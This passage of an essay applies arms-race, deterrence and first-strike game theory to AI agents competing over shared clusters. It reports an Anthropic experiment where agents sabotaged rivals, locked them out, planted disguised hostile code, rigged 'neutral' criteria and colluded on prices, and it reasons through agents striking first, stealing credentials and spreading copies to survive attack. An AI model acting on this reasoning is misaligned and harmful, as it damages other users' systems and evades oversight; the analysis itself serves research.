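Jervis also distinguished two things that people mean when they say that attack has the advantage. One is that an attacker would do better to strike than to wait, which matters most in a crisis. The other is that a defender has to spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar that its rival spends on attack, which matters most for arms races. The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had already described races of this kind with two equations:

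dx/dt = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

dy/dt = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' stocks of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the speeds at which the stocks grow. The numbers *a* and *b* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while *m* and *n* measure restraint, or how strongly the cost of a side's own stock holds it back. The numbers *g* and *h* stand for grievances, which make a side arm even if its rival has no arms, and they would be negative if there were goodwill instead.

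Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1, *m* and *n* are both 2, and *g* and *h* are both 3. Each side then settles at 3 units of arms, where the pressure to arm (3 from the rival's stock and 3 from grievance) equals the restraint (2 × 3). If one side adds a unit, the other eventually adds *b*/*n*, or half a unit, in response. The first side then adds a quarter of a unit. Each full round is a quarter of the size of the one before, so the race dies out.

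In general, each round is *ab*/*mn* times as large as the last, so the race settles if *mn* is greater than *ab*. If *a* and *b* were 3 instead of 1, each round would be 2.25 times as large as the last and the race would never settle. Jervis's argument about defence gives one reason for *a* and *b* to be small. If defence takes few resources, a side can restore its safety by adding less than its rival did.

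Speed alone doesn't change whether an arms race settles or runs away. If AI agents make both sides ten times faster, all six numbers rise tenfold, so *mn* and *ab* each rise a hundredfold and whichever was larger still is. The levels at which the two sides settle don't change either. But a race that would have settled in ten months settles in one, and people have a tenth of the time to step in when a race is running away.

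Agents could make an arms race unstable if they speed up the reactions but not the restraint. In the earlier example, where the race settled, raising only *a* and *b* tenfold would take *ab* from 1 to 100 while *mn* stayed at 4, and the race would escalate without limit. This could happen if agents respond to one another within minutes while people review the budgets every quarter.

In Richardson's equations, neither side considers why the other is arming and neither can attack, so an arms race that levels off in the model could still end in war. Jervis nevertheless thought the equations fitted the years before 1914 well.

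### When hostility feeds hostility and when it deters

Fear of a rival makes a party more aggressive in a Stag Hunt and more cautious in Chicken. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) worked out which conditions put two sides in each game.

In their model, two players each hold part of a disputed territory. Each can leave things alone or claim more, and a claim commits the player to fight unless the other gives way. If only one player makes a claim, the other sees it and chooses whether to concede or fight, and in a fight the claimant may have an advantage from moving first. If both make claims, they fight on equal terms. Making a claim also has a cost, such as money or reputation, and only the player making the claim knows how large it is.

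Suppose, for example, that two players each hold half of a territory. Each values the whole territory at 1, half of it at 0.75 and none of it at 0. A player who moves first wins 90% of fights, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If only one player makes a claim, the other has a 10% chance of winning a fight, so it expects 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting, no better than conceding everything. If both make claims, each wins half the time and expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

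Before subtracting the cost of making a claim, a player gains 0.4 by claiming if its rival also claims (0.4 instead of 0), but only 0.25 if the rival is peaceful (1 instead of 0.75). A player for whom a claim costs 0.3 will therefore make one only if it expects its rival to do so. This is a Stag Hunt, in which each player's hostility encourages the other's.

Now suppose that each side loses 0.4 in a fight. Claiming still gains 0.25 against a peaceful rival, but only 0.1 against a hostile one. A player that must give up 0.2 to make a claim will now do so only if it expects its rival to hold back, so the game is Chicken and an aggressive rival deters the player.

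Baliga and Sjöström find that this holds generally. Conflict is a Stag Hunt if fighting does fairly little harm, moving first brings a large advantage, and losing some of what one has matters more than gaining the same amount. Otherwise it is Chicken, including whenever moving first brings no advantage. If the prize is all or nothing, so that half of it is worth little, the game is always Chicken. This may apply to agents competing for a single contract or for control of a single system.

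Building trust helps in a Stag Hunt, as the spiral model predicts, but looking weak is dangerous in Chicken, as the deterrence model predicts. New technology can move two sides from one game to the other. For example, a missile shield that makes war much less destructive could turn Chicken into a Stag Hunt. Good backups might have the same effect on AI agents, since an agent that can quickly restore itself has less to lose from a fight. But backups also make a first strike less effective, which works against this shift.

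This result assumes that a player that holds back can always avoid a fight by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström note that if players instead feared surprise attacks that led automatically to conflict, a large first-mover advantage could produce a Stag Hunt even when both sides would lose a great deal from conflict. An agent that loses its credentials in a disarming strike never gets the chance to concede, so this second case may fit AI agents better than the main result does. If so, increasing the losses from war between them would not be enough to make them cautious.

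### Reassurance

An agent that suspects it is in a spiral can try to show that it is peaceful. Saying so achieves little, because an aggressor would say the same. The agent has to do something an aggressor wouldn't be willing to do.

Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a peaceful agent, which expects years of cooperation, but only 6 to an aggressor, which would use the trust to make one successful attack. Both would give up 4 to be trusted, so a concession of that size doesn't show which agent is peaceful. Neither would give up 12. Only the peaceful agent would give up 8, so a concession of that size gives its neighbour good reason to be reassured. Kydd argues similarly that a state's concession is unconvincing if it has no military value, and that even a peaceful state won't make one that is too risky. In his model, weak states and those that would suffer most from an arms race or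 a war are especially likely to show their good intentions by not arming.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model of reassurance in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted.

Useful concessions often make the rival safer. Jervis recalls that some American analysts around 1960 thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival has less reason to panic. He also recommends inspections, and splitting large deals into many small ones so that neither side gains much by cheating once.

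Reassurance gets much harder if one side is about to become far stronger. In the example above, if a successful attack would be worth 15 to the aggressor, it would be willing to make any concession that a peaceful agent would make, so other agents could not use concessions to tell the two apart. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem in the case where the United States might gain overwhelming power from advanced AI. An aggressive government could make concessions now and break its promises once it was dominant.

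Patell and Guest add that a government's aims can change, as an agent's can, so even a sincere promise may not last. They therefore also consider measures that would make an attack very difficult or impossible, instead of only leaving the attacker worse off. Two agents on a cluster could do something similar by both giving up administrator rights to a third party, but they would then have to trust it.

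Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states rely on deterrence, by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance in AI. If the threat is believable, states don't have to trust one another's intentions. But a state that hardens its data centres against sabotage may appear to be preparing to ignore the threat, and one that prepares to carry out sabotage may appear to want to cripple its rivals and pull ahead. Patell and Guest object that such arguments leave out the possibility of building trust deliberately.

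Sometimes even complete openness about motives would not help. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) calls this a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides would give up any chance of expansion in return for safety, but changes in technology or their relative strength prevent them from being safe.

### Three agents and one server

It is hard to tell which model fits a conflict because, as Jervis notes, fear and greed can produce the same hostile acts. He therefore looked for motives in the archives, but even these can be ambiguous. Khrushchev seems to have wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on West Berlin, which looks like greed. But he probably wanted that pressure to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which looks like fear. AI agents often write out their reasoning as they work, which gives researchers a similar record, but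 the reasons an agent writes down may not be the real ones.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a conflict of this kind. Researchers ran three copies of one model on separate virtual machines and told each to rewrite the same application backend in a different programming language. The backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model they tested. They designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

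All the models quickly assumed the other agents were getting in their way on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's, and the sabotage grew more aggressive as the runs went on. Agents wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, locked rivals out of their accounts and planted hostile code that looked as if another agent had written it. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, planned to disguise its server as a rival's so that the rival's guard program would leave it alone.

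Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some in passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, and some never settled. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

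Before a truce, the agents typically worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. Many then left each other apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers accepted the result. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

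The early part of the conflict fits the spiral model well. The agents interpreted interference as malice and responded with sabotage, which gave the others good reason to think them malicious. The conflict often ended once the agents understood one another's instructions, as Butterfield would have expected. Anthropic thinks the older models escalated most because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

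But the agents also had a real conflict of goals. The program could end up in only one language, so two of the three had to fail, however well they understood or reassured each other. Each also had something to gain by stopping a rival's work, even if that rival would never have interfered with its own, so fear was not needed to start the fight.

The truces therefore required agents not only to have correct beliefs but also to care about something more than finishing the job, such as avoiding damage or letting a person decide. When the losers of a contest gave in, they abandoned what their users had asked for. Peace between agents can also harm other people, as it did in another of Anthropic's tests, where agents running competing shops colluded on prices.

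Yielding didn't lead to the further demands that the deterrence model predicts, because an agent that gave up lost only the program. An agent that controlled something its rivals could use against it might have fared worse by yielding.

The high rate of truces is encouraging, but in some runs the Mythos models made peace only after locking the others out. A truce was still possible then because a lockout can be undone. If the first strike had destroyed the other agents or left them unable to negotiate, it would have been too late for the attacker to make peace. The three agents were also copies of one model, and Anthropic found that such copies tend to act alike, so truces may be rarer between agents from different companies.

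To find out whether agents will attack out of fear alone, researchers would need to give them tasks that don't conflict, along with the power to lock one another out.

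## When striking first becomes the rational choice

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling, uses a burglary to explain how two sides that both want peace might still fight. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may fire first because he thinks the man is about to shoot, or because he thinks the man expects him to shoot.

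In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether fear could lead two rational parties to start a war that neither wants. Each side may begin with only a slight temptation to attack, too weak to act on, but these temptations might multiply as each side worries about the other's worry. He noted that business partners who could each run off with the joint funds face the same problem. Two AI agents that can lock each other out of a shared cluster face it too.

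### How likely an attack has to be

Suppose that two agents each choose, at the same moment, whether to hold back or strike. One agent's payoffs look like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | V | S |
| Strike | F | W |

F is the payoff for striking first, W for a simultaneous attack, and S for holding back while the rival strikes. V is the value of lasting peace. If peace brings a gain of π in every period, and the agent values a gain δ times as much for each period it is delayed (with δ below 1), then V = π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ). With π at 1 and δ at 0.9, V is 10. If F is 9, W is 4 and S is 2, both agents prefer lasting peace to any other outcome, as in the Stag Hunt.

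Now let *p* be the chance that the rival strikes. Holding back brings (1 − *p*)V + *p*S on average, and striking brings (1 − *p*)F + *p*W. Striking is better if

*p*(W − S) > (1 − *p*)(V − F)

The left side is what the agent saves by striking when its rival attacks, weighted by the chance that this happens. The right side is what it throws away by attacking a peaceful rival, weighted in the same way. Solving for *p*, the agent should strike if

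*p* > (V − F) / ((V − F) + (W − S))

With these numbers the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. An agent that estimates a 40% chance of attack should therefore strike, although it would much rather have peace.

Schelling gave a version of this rule in a footnote. Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk" and used it to judge military policy. His formula is (V − F)/(V − S), because he assumed that whoever strikes gets the full benefit of going first, even if the rival was about to strike too. In the example, that assumption lowers the threshold from one third to one eighth, so an agent confident of striking first would start a war at a much lower perceived risk of being attacked.

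Ellsberg applied this to the idea of putting American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles could do great damage in an American first strike, but Soviet forces could easily destroy them beforehand. They would therefore have made waiting much more dangerous for the Soviet Union without doing much to deter a Soviet attack. They would also have made an American attack more tempting, so both sides' thresholds would have fallen. An agent does something similar if it obtains a password to its rival's systems that the rival could cancel at any moment, because the password is very useful in a first strike but nearly useless afterwards.

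### Schelling's answer

Schelling first tried to add up the layers of fear: the chance that the rival wants to attack, the chance that it thinks I want to, the chance that it thinks I think it wants to, and so on. He found no way to calculate one layer from the last, so each had to be guessed separately. Instead, he gave each side some chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness or accident, and assumed that both sides knew both chances.

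With his payoffs, a side struck first if the chance that the other would attack senselessly was above one half. If each side's chance was 20%, both accepted the risk and held back. If one side's chance was 80%, the other struck in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, struck as well. Fear of attack therefore either left the chance of war unchanged or made war certain. One unreliable party was enough to cause a war, however reliable the other was.

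Schelling found a multiplier effect when people act from nervousness instead of calculation, because each person's nervousness increases the other's. A calm party can behave in much the same way if it relies on an imperfect warning system. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, which can trigger mistaken retaliation. When one side makes its alarm more sensitive, the other usually has more to fear and adjusts its own.

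Suppose each agent's chance of attacking by mistake is 2% plus 50% of its rival's chance. Both chances settle at 4%. If each agent adds 90% of its rival's chance instead, they settle at 20%. If each adds 95%, they settle at 40%, which is above the threshold of one third, so both agents would strike on purpose.

Both sides would be safer if they made their alarms less sensitive, but neither can easily check that the other has done so, because an alarm's sensitivity depends much on private instructions for interpreting evidence. Schelling suggested improving the other side's alarm instead. If two distrustful partners each need a padlock on the vault and one can't afford it, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, an agent could give better access logs to a neighbouring agent that is quick to suspect an attack, so that it mistakes fewer routine changes for attacks.

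### What a slight doubt can do

In Schelling's basic model, both sides know the odds exactly. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel asked what happens if they don't. Two players decide in each period whether to be peaceful or attack. If both are peaceful, each receives π and the game continues. Any attack ends the game. A player who attacks alone receives F and the other receives S, while each receives W if both attack. F is the largest of these three payoffs and S the smallest.

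Two incentives matter in this game. The predatory incentive, F − V, is a player's gain from attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive incentive, W − S, is how much better off the player is attacking than waiting when the rival attacks.

If both players know what peace is worth, and each knows that the other knows, and so on without end, peace is possible whenever V is at least F. A victim's losses don't affect this condition, because nobody expects to be struck in a peaceful equilibrium.

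Chassang and Padró i Miquel then let the gain from peace vary a little and gave each player its own slightly inaccurate reading of it. Peace can now last only if V − F is greater than W − S. Otherwise both attack at once, even if the errors are tiny. In the example, the outcome depends on S:

| | S = 2 | S = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from attacking a peaceful rival (V − F) | 1 | 1 |
| Saving from striking when the rival strikes (W − S) | 2 | 0.5 |
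| Threshold | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| With shared knowledge | Peace is possible | Peace is possible |
| With slight private doubt | War | Peace is possible |

Attacking a peaceful rival is equally unattractive in both columns. The columns differ only in how badly a victim fares, and this determines whether peace can last. Peace is not guaranteed even in the second column, because two agents that are each sure the other will strike will both strike.

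Tiny errors in estimating the value of peace have a large effect. Suppose that value is one number, which each agent estimates to within 0.1, and that S is 2. An agent whose estimate is below 9 will strike no matter what its rival does, because it expects more from a successful attack than from peace.

If all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely, an agent whose estimate is 9.05 has about a 28% chance of facing a rival whose estimate is below 9. It would give up almost nothing by attacking, so its threshold is only about 2%, and it strikes too. An agent at 9.15 then has to worry about rivals at 9.05, so it also strikes, which worries agents with slightly higher estimates.

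The fear stops spreading at a threshold, the estimate of the value of peace at which an agent can just tolerate an even chance of attack. An agent whose estimate is exactly at the threshold thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, however small the errors are. When S is 2, the threshold is 11, and both agents strike because the true value of peace is only 10. When S is 3.5, the threshold is 9.5 and both can hold back.

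This is the burglar's problem again. An agent whose estimate is 10 knows its rival's is at least 9.8, but the rival may think the first agent's is as low as 9.6. After three more steps of "it may think that I think", the chain reaches 9, where an agent would attack regardless. Smaller errors only make the chain longer, so if the estimates were accurate to within 0.01, it would take fifty steps instead of five.

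So fear of each other's fear can lead rational players to attack, which is the result Schelling had looked for. Chassang and Padró i Miquel describe their model as a formal version of his idea. The fear can start only if there is some chance, however remote, that peace is worth so little to a player that it would attack even without that fear. Agents that could see each other's estimates directly would also avoid the problem.

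Political scientists had doubted that fear alone could make striking first rational. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states that both preferred peace would fail to coordinate on it, since they could simply talk. He also cited Robert Powell's *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), which describes games that stay completely stable even though striking first has advantages.

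But an agent that plans to strike would also promise peace, since it gets 9 if its rival holds back and only 4 if its rival strikes too. A better reason to doubt the result is that it requires both agents to follow the whole chain of reasoning. With the numbers above, an agent that stopped after two or three steps would see no reason to strike at an estimate of 10. More thorough reasoning could therefore make agents more dangerous to each other, though only experiments can show whether people or AI agents reason like this.

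### More weapons, unequal strength and outside help

Chassang and Padró i Miquel wanted to explain why weapons seem to prevent some wars and feed others. Many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing a direct war between the superpowers, but blame semi-automatic guns for feeding civil wars in Africa. With shared knowledge, more weapons on both sides always make peace easier, because even a successful attacker suffers more, which lowers F. With private doubts, the effect also depends on how much worse the weapons make things for the victim.

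These invented numbers show how the effect can reverse, with V still at 10:

| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | V − F | W − S | With slight doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 9 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Peace is possible |
| More | 8.8 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | War |
| Overwhelming | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.2 | Peace is possible |

In the middle row, the weapons hurt a victim much more than an attacker, so nobody wants to be the victim. In the bottom row, everyone loses nearly everything whoever starts, so there is little point in striking first. Baliga and Sjöström, using a different model, also found that the chance of conflict doesn't always fall as fighting becomes more damaging.

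A tool that cancels a rival's credentials in one step belongs in the middle row, because it ruins the victim and leaves the attacker almost unharmed. The power to crash the shared cluster is closer to the bottom row. That is a weak reason to give agents this power, since the model assumes that players attack only by choice, and a faulty agent could crash the cluster by accident.

Unequal strength can also help. With shared knowledge it never does, because the stronger side has more to gain from attacking. With private doubts it can calm both sides, since the stronger has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker gains little by launching one. For two unequal agents, peace can last if neither would gain by attacking a peaceful rival and

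(V − F₁)(V − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂)

Two equal agents with the original numbers fail this test, because 1 × 1 is less than 2 × 2. Suppose instead that the stronger agent has an F of 9.5, a W of 8.5 and an S of 8, while the weaker has 2, 1 and 0.5. The left side is now 0.5 × 8, or 4, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so peace is possible. But if the stronger agent's F rose above 10, it would attack out of greed. The weaker agent therefore has to stay strong enough that the stronger one would get less from attacking than from peace. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that outsiders may be wrong to try to make two rivals equal.

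In another paper, on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that a shield on only one side, by contrast, limits the other side's ability to retaliate, so a strong country that acquires one has more to gain from attacking.

An outsider can also promise to step in and stop a war. With shared knowledge, promising to arrive late is worse for peace than promising never to come, because it shortens the war an attacker has to fear. With private doubts, the promise to arrive late also reassures possible victims. Suppose an administrator will step in a few hours after any fight begins, and that this raises F from 9 to 9.1, W from 4 to 4.6 and S from 2 to 3.8. An agent that attacks a peaceful rival now loses only 0.9 instead of 1. But the gain from striking when the rival strikes falls from 2 to 0.8, so peace becomes possible.

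Late help is most useful when the victim of a first strike keeps falling further behind. If victims can soon hit back and catch up, only early help does any good, and a promise of late help makes war more likely. An agent that has lost its login can do little to recover on its own, so even a slow rescue is probably worth promising.

### Promises that nothing enforces

In all these examples, peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack. When it isn't, each side would attack even if it trusted the other. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Both would welcome a truce, but neither can believe the other's promise to keep it. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a dead victim can't retaliate. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to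 fighting but at least one of them would break it.

A large first-strike advantage can create a commitment problem even if the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Suppose two agents share 100 processors, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 by fighting. If whoever attacks first wins everything 70% of the time, each expects 70 − 10 = 60 from attacking. Each will keep the peace only if it has at least 60 processors, but together they would need 120. If the attacker wins 55% of the time, each needs only 45, so any split from 45–55 to 55–45 is stable.

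Fearon doubted that the advantages of striking first often cause a war by themselves. European leaders in 1914 believed these advantages were huge, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thought these advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer deals that both sides can accept.

### When power is shifting

Fearon thought preventive motives were more common than preemptive ones. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Preventive wars also come from a commitment problem, because a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows when this problem leads to war.

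Suppose two agents share a cluster. Using all of it for one period is worth 1, and the discount factor δ is 0.99, so the whole cluster is worth 100 over time. A fight would destroy a tenth of that value and give the rest to the winner permanently. Each agent has an even chance of winning, so each expects 45 from fighting now. But one of them will get a better model in the next period, which will raise its chance of winning to 70%. From then on it can demand 63% of the cluster, because it could expect that much from a fight, leaving its rival with 37%.

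Even if the rising agent lets its rival use the whole cluster in the meantime, the rival gets only one period of full use before its share drops to 37%. Waiting is worth about 37.6 to the rival, so it strikes now. If the upgrade had raised the rising agent's chance of winning to only 55%, the rival could have kept just over half of the cluster and would have had no reason to fight.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the same improvement, from 50% to 70%, arrived in equal steps over 20 periods, the rising agent could offer its rival the whole cluster for all 20. Waiting would be worth about 48.5 to the rival, more than the 45 it expects from fighting. The rising agent would accept this too, because it always expects more from waiting than from fighting. In Powell's terms, war comes when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides save by not fighting.

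Powell argues that preemptive wars work the same way. An agent that could strike first but holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power just as an upgrade does.

As Fearon stresses, the declining side in these models fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack. Better information might have helped the burglar, but it wouldn't help here unless something will still hold the rising agent to today's terms once it is stronger.

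This result is worrying for AI agents because their power can jump overnight. A principal can switch to a better model or rent twice as much hardware, and its rival may have no time to collect compensation. The problem is worse when the agents take turns in the lead. If whichever agent upgraded last has a 70% chance of winning, the leader expects 63 from fighting now and no more than about 37.6 from waiting, so every new leader has a reason to strike. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to governments and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before advanced AI arrives.

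Striking first can be rational even without a shift in power. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might itself drive the United States to war. Powell uses this example to show that peace can cost too much to keep. Suppose that each agent has half of the cluster, worth 50 points, but uses 15 of those points to guard against the other. Peace is then worth 35 to each, and a fight, after which the winner needs no guards, is worth 45. Defences that took few enough points would remove this motive, even if the agents trusted each other no more than before.

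Fearon's remedy for preventive war is for the rising side to give away some of its new strength. European powers used to "compensate" one another this way when one of them gained territory. An agent that is about to get a better model could let its rival use it too, which is much easier than a state handing over a province.

Fearon found that a side can keep making concessions without a war as long as each one shifts power only slightly. A concession that shifts power suddenly, such as giving up a mountain pass, can start a war. In Powell's analysis, if fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a shift becomes dangerous when it changes the chance of winning by about 11 percentage points. Agents can trade processors a few at a time, but administrator rights usually change hands all at once.

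## Surviving the first blow

An agent that can recover from any attack within minutes has little reason to strike first, and its rivals gain little by attacking it. In the last section's notation, good recovery raises the victim's payoff (S) and lowers the attacker's (F). Nuclear strategists spent decades working out what it takes to survive a first strike, and much of their work applies to software.

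### What an attack leaves behind

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the common view that two countries with nuclear weapons would deter each other automatically. He quoted a journalist who thought a Russian attack would be madness even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach Russia. Even at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, each bomber would have roughly a one in a million chance of surviving the attack, so the chance that any survived would be about one in 100,000.

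Matching a rival's weapons therefore doesn't deter it if those weapons would be lost in the first attack. Deterrence requires a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after absorbing that attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliating force has to clear, and each has a rough equivalent for an agent:

| Hurdle for a nuclear force | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
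| Operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents | Keep copies up to date without breaking anything |
| Survive the attack | Have a working copy left |
| Decide to retaliate and pass on the order | Notice the attack and get any permission it needs |
| Reach enemy territory | Still have network access and valid credentials |
| Get past the enemy's defences | Get past the rival's defences |
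| Destroy targets that the enemy has sheltered | Do damage that the rival can't quickly repair |

If an agent has an 80% chance of clearing each hurdle, it clears all six only about 26% of the time. A backup helps mainly with the second hurdle, surviving the attack. Wohlstetter noted that missile submarines were good at surviving but hard to send orders to, and a copy on a disconnected machine has the same problem. An attacker can hardly reach the copy, but the copy can't tell that the main one is gone, so somebody has to start it and restore its access.

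Allies can help an agent recover from a first strike by holding parts of its recovery key. Suppose an agent splits the key among five allies so that any three can restore its access, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of disabling each ally. The attacker has to disable at least three to block recovery, and has less than a 1% chance of doing so. But any three allies could also use the key to take over the agent, so the agent has to trust them.

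Agents have an advantage over nuclear powers because they can be restored from backups, whereas a country can't restore a destroyed city and so depends on the threat of retaliation. If an agent is running again ten minutes after an attack, the attack may have been pointless even without retaliation, unless those ten minutes were enough for the rival to take what they were fighting over.

### Measuring the pressure to strike

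Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, later tried to measure the temptation to strike first. One of them, the retired general Glenn Kent, describes the work in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). The usual calculation compared what the Soviet Union would lose by attacking with what it would lose by doing nothing, which was zero. Kent thought that in a crisis, both sides would instead compare striking first with waiting and perhaps going second. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither side thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis.

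Kent gave each side a cost of war:

cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted)

Damage is the share of what a side values that the war destroys. The weight of 0.3 means that each side cares less about hurting its enemy than about being hurt. If both sides suffer 70% damage, each side's cost is 0.7 for its own damage plus 0.3 × 0.3 for the undamaged 30% of its enemy, or 0.79. Kent then divided each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, and multiplied the two ratios. The resulting index is 1 if neither side gains anything by going first, and 0 if either could strike first at no cost.

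Suppose two equal agents keep everything on one shared machine. An agent that strikes first loses 20% of what it values and destroys 80% of what its rival values, so its cost is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26. The victim's cost is 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the victim's is 0.25 for each agent, and the index is about 0.06. If both agents also keep copies elsewhere, so that the attacker loses 60% and destroys only 70%, the costs are 0.69 and 0.82, and the index rises to about 0.71.

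Kent used the index to compare different forces and didn't think its absolute value meant much. The index also leaves out how likely the rival is to attack, which the threshold in the last section depends on. Surprisingly, by this measure, reducing the number of weapons could make a first strike more tempting, for instance if a country scrapped submarines without keeping a larger share of the rest at sea, while adding weapons did no harm as long as each side kept a large force that the other couldn't target.

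An earlier calculation of Kent's shows how two sides can fail to be safe with any number of weapons. In the 1960s, two professors proposed that each superpower keep its mobile missiles inside an area of 2,500 square kilometres, which would make them easier to count. Kent assumed that each side wanted 300 missiles to survive an attack, and that each attacking missile destroyed everything within 3.5 square kilometres. His formula gives the following numbers of survivors if one side fires everything it has at the other:

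| Missiles on each side | Survivors in 2,500 km² | Survivors in 3,000 km² |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 228 | 251 |
| 700 | 263 | 309 |
| 1,000 | 247 | 311 |
| 1,500 | 184 | 261 |

In the smaller area, the two sides can never both have 300 surviving missiles. Beyond about 700 missiles each, adding more to both sides leaves fewer survivors, because every missile can also be used against the other side's missiles. In a slightly larger area, both sides can have 300 survivors if each starts with between about 600 and 1,200 missiles. Two agents that share a small cluster may be in a similar position to the two sides in the smaller area. If every running copy can also attack, adding copies could make both agents less safe, whereas moving some copies to another cluster would help them both.

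*Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001) uses similar costs but makes it uncertain which side will get the chance to strike first. In one example, going first costs a side 0.33 and going second costs 0.74. The two sides are so hostile that even peace costs each of them 0.38, because it leaves the enemy unharmed. A side that was sure of going first would choose war. With an even chance of going first or second, its expected cost is about 0.54, so neither side wants to build up the forces that would make such a war possible. This holds as long as each side's chance of going first is between 12% and 88%. But a side that already has those forces and gets the chance to go first will still strike, since 0.33 is less than 0.38, so the uncertainty discourages the build-up more than the strike.

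### Fifty copies and one flaw

Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each copy of an agent, and that its attempts succeed or fail independently. If there are 10 copies, the chance that it destroys them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If there are 50, the chance is about 0.5%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that every copy has the same flaw, and that the attacker can use it to destroy them all:

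| Copies | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 38% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 5.0% |

The risk never falls below 5%, however many copies the agent makes. Copies of one agent usually run the same model and software, and similar agents tend to fail in similar ways, so a shared flaw is quite likely in practice. Going from 50 copies to 100 reduces the risk by only half a percentage point. If the agent instead ran 25 of its 50 copies on different software that had a separate 5% chance of a flaw, the risk would fall to about 1.4%.

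The 90% stands for the balance between attack and defence, and the number of copies an agent needs depends heavily on it. If the copies share no flaw, an agent that wants to keep the chance of total loss below 1% needs 7 copies when an attack destroys each with a probability of 50%, 44 copies at 90% and 459 at 99%.

One survivor may also be too few to respond effectively. With 50 copies and a 90% chance of losing each, five survive on average. If an effective response takes three, there is about an 11% chance that too few will survive.

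Wohlstetter thought spreading out bombers was worthwhile only up to a point, because the attacker could add missiles more cheaply than the defender could add bases. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile that might destroy it cost about $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one. Storing another copy of an agent costs very little, but an attacker that has found a way into one copy may be able to use it against the others for almost nothing.

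### Precautions that alarm the neighbours

A stored copy can't attack anyone until it is run. An agent that starts forty new copies during a dispute may only be trying to make sure some survive, but its neighbour sees forty possible attackers.

Kent found a similar problem with nuclear alerts. By his index, sending submarines to sea or getting bombers ready makes a first strike less attractive to both sides, because the forces become harder to destroy. Most people assume these steps make war more likely, but the index covers only the forces themselves. Kent treated misread intentions and stress as separate causes of war, and he didn't think anyone could quantify them. He preferred forces that were hard to destroy on an ordinary day, since those need no special action in a crisis. Agents could likewise make backups routinely while relations are calm, and store most of them instead of running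 them.
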